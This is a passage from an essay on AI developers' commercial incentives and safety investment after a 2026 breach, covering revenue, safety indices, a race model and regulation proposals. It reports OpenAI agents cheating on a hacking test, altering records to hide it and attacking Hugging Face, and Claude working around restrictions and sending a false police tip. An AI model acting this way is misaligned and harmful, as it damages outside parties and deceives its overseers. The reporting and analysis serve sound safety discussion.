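OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn, but no published figures isolate the effect of the breach on its sales. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised, WSJ reports* (2026), a summary of press reports, puts annualised revenue (the monthly figure multiplied by 12) at about $50 billion in early December. That was the same as two months before and almost a fifth below OpenAI's forecast.

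The reports mainly attribute OpenAI's stalled revenue growth to a weak reception for GPT-6.2 Astra, as does the headline of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. That explanation is incomplete if growth had already stalled by early October, because Artificial Analysis did not publish its results for GPT-6.2 until November. Google also released its Gemini 4 models in the autumn, and some customers may have left over the breach or the states' lawsuits. Separating these causes would require surveying the customers who left, or comparing customers who had heard of the breach with those who hadn't.

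If the press is right about GPT-6.2, customers punished OpenAI within weeks for a product they found disappointing. That would be good evidence that customers respond to quality, but it would not show that they respond to harm done to others. Some buyers value the hacking ability that OpenAI's agents misused in July, and the company told reporters that it sees new opportunities in selling cybersecurity products.

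### Anthropic takes its tests offline

Anthropic had similar problems on a smaller scale. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

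Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal. The police site had marked the tip as spam, but the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This makes the tests less realistic, because an agent may behave differently on the real web than on a copy, so the company gave up some information to protect people outside it.

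This case had not harmed customers either. The timing suggests that OpenAI's breach made other developers check their own records more closely. Lotz mentions reports in late September of tens of thousands of other possible cases of agents misbehaving. Anthropic had reason to expect that investigators would ask it the same questions they were asking OpenAI. So an accident at one company can lead to safety work at another, which the race model leaves out.

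### How much do developers spend on safety?

No leading developer publishes a regular, audited figure for its safety spending, so outsiders cannot check whether that spending rises after an accident or falls when a rival catches up. OpenAI wrote in August that it was investing "significantly more" computing power in monitoring, but did not give an amount.

The best-known figure for safety investment comes from OpenAI, which pledged in July 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. OpenAI broke up the team that month. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat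 to shiny products".

Staff numbers are no better as a measure of safety investment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of very powerful AI there had left. This was one person's estimate, and it covered only one kind of safety work. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more researchers. They told NPR in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. The dismissals don't show how much OpenAI spends on safety, but if the researchers are right, other employees may become less willing to report problems that customers cannot see.

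The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades the companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe that could threaten humanity. The panel relied on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a company can improve its grade by disclosing more. The grades also came before the breach, which revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring that no public document had shown.

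Even with better accounts, developers would have to decide what counts as safety. Training a model to admit that it doesn't know an answer makes it a better product and may also prevent harm to a patient. A developer could report the whole cost of that training as safety spending, or none of it.

### Does work that buyers reward protect other people?

Some of the work that makes AI products more reliable also makes them safer. The agents in the breach were cheating on a test and altering records to hide it. A customer whose coding agent fakes a successful test has a smaller version of the same problem and will pay to have it fixed. If developers can train models to be honest about whether they have finished a job, they protect both the customer and the people an agent might otherwise harm while trying to cover up a failure.

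Customers also pay for agents that keep trying when a task is difficult. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed with one another before and during the attack. OpenAI concluded that persistence is valuable but can make misbehaviour worse. Agents that gave up sooner would have been safer for Hugging Face, but they would also be less useful to programmers with difficult bugs.

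*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared many models' scores on safety tests with their general ability. Scores on some tests, including one for truthfulness, mostly rose as models became more capable, so developers would have improved them anyway while building better products. Other risks grew with ability. For example, more capable models also knew more that could help someone build a weapon. If a developer only follows its customers' wishes, its models will therefore make fewer mistakes, but they may become more dangerous to people who aren't customers.

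Even safeguards that protect outsiders work only where the developer uses them. OpenAI believes the protections on its commercial products would have recognised the attack as unsafe, but it had left them off to measure the models' full hacking ability. This was reasonable, since a developer needs to know what its model can do before deciding how to restrict it. But it meant that the safeguards OpenAI had built to make its products acceptable to customers did not protect Hugging Face.

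### Why developers ask for rules

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed its part in the breach, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development done by AI. In September, Dario Amodei, who had already complained of the commercial pressure on Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed his call.

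In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require leading developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block dangerous training. After building a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

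The race model explains why a company might sincerely ask for a law requiring full precautions but refuse to take them without one. With μ at 1 and e at 0.5, the five teams that know nobody's capability each choose a safety level of 0.4 and have an expected payoff of 0.24. If all five had to take full precautions, each would still have a 20% chance of winning, and its expected payoff would rise to 0.60. But if one team took full precautions while the others stayed at 0.4, its chance of winning would fall to 0.2% and its expected payoff to about 0.20.

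Developers could change what they stand to gain from winning the AI race, rather than its rules, by promising to share extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study such a promise, which would leave the losers better off. Anthropic has tried to reduce pressure from shareholders. Its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public gives outside shareholders almost no control, which should make it easier for the company to accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but customers could still move to a faster rival.

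David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Like wider liability, such a law would burden newcomers more than the leading companies, which might welcome the protection. We would expect the leading companies to support rules whether they fear a catastrophe or competition.

The details of a law would be better evidence of why a company wanted it. The waiting period would first delay whichever company had the strongest model and give its rivals two or three months to catch up, so it would be an odd request from a market leader that only wanted protection. Established companies could more easily use compulsory testing against newcomers, especially if they helped write the tests. Limiting the law to models above a high capability threshold would spare most small developers, but not one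 that was about to overtake the leaders.
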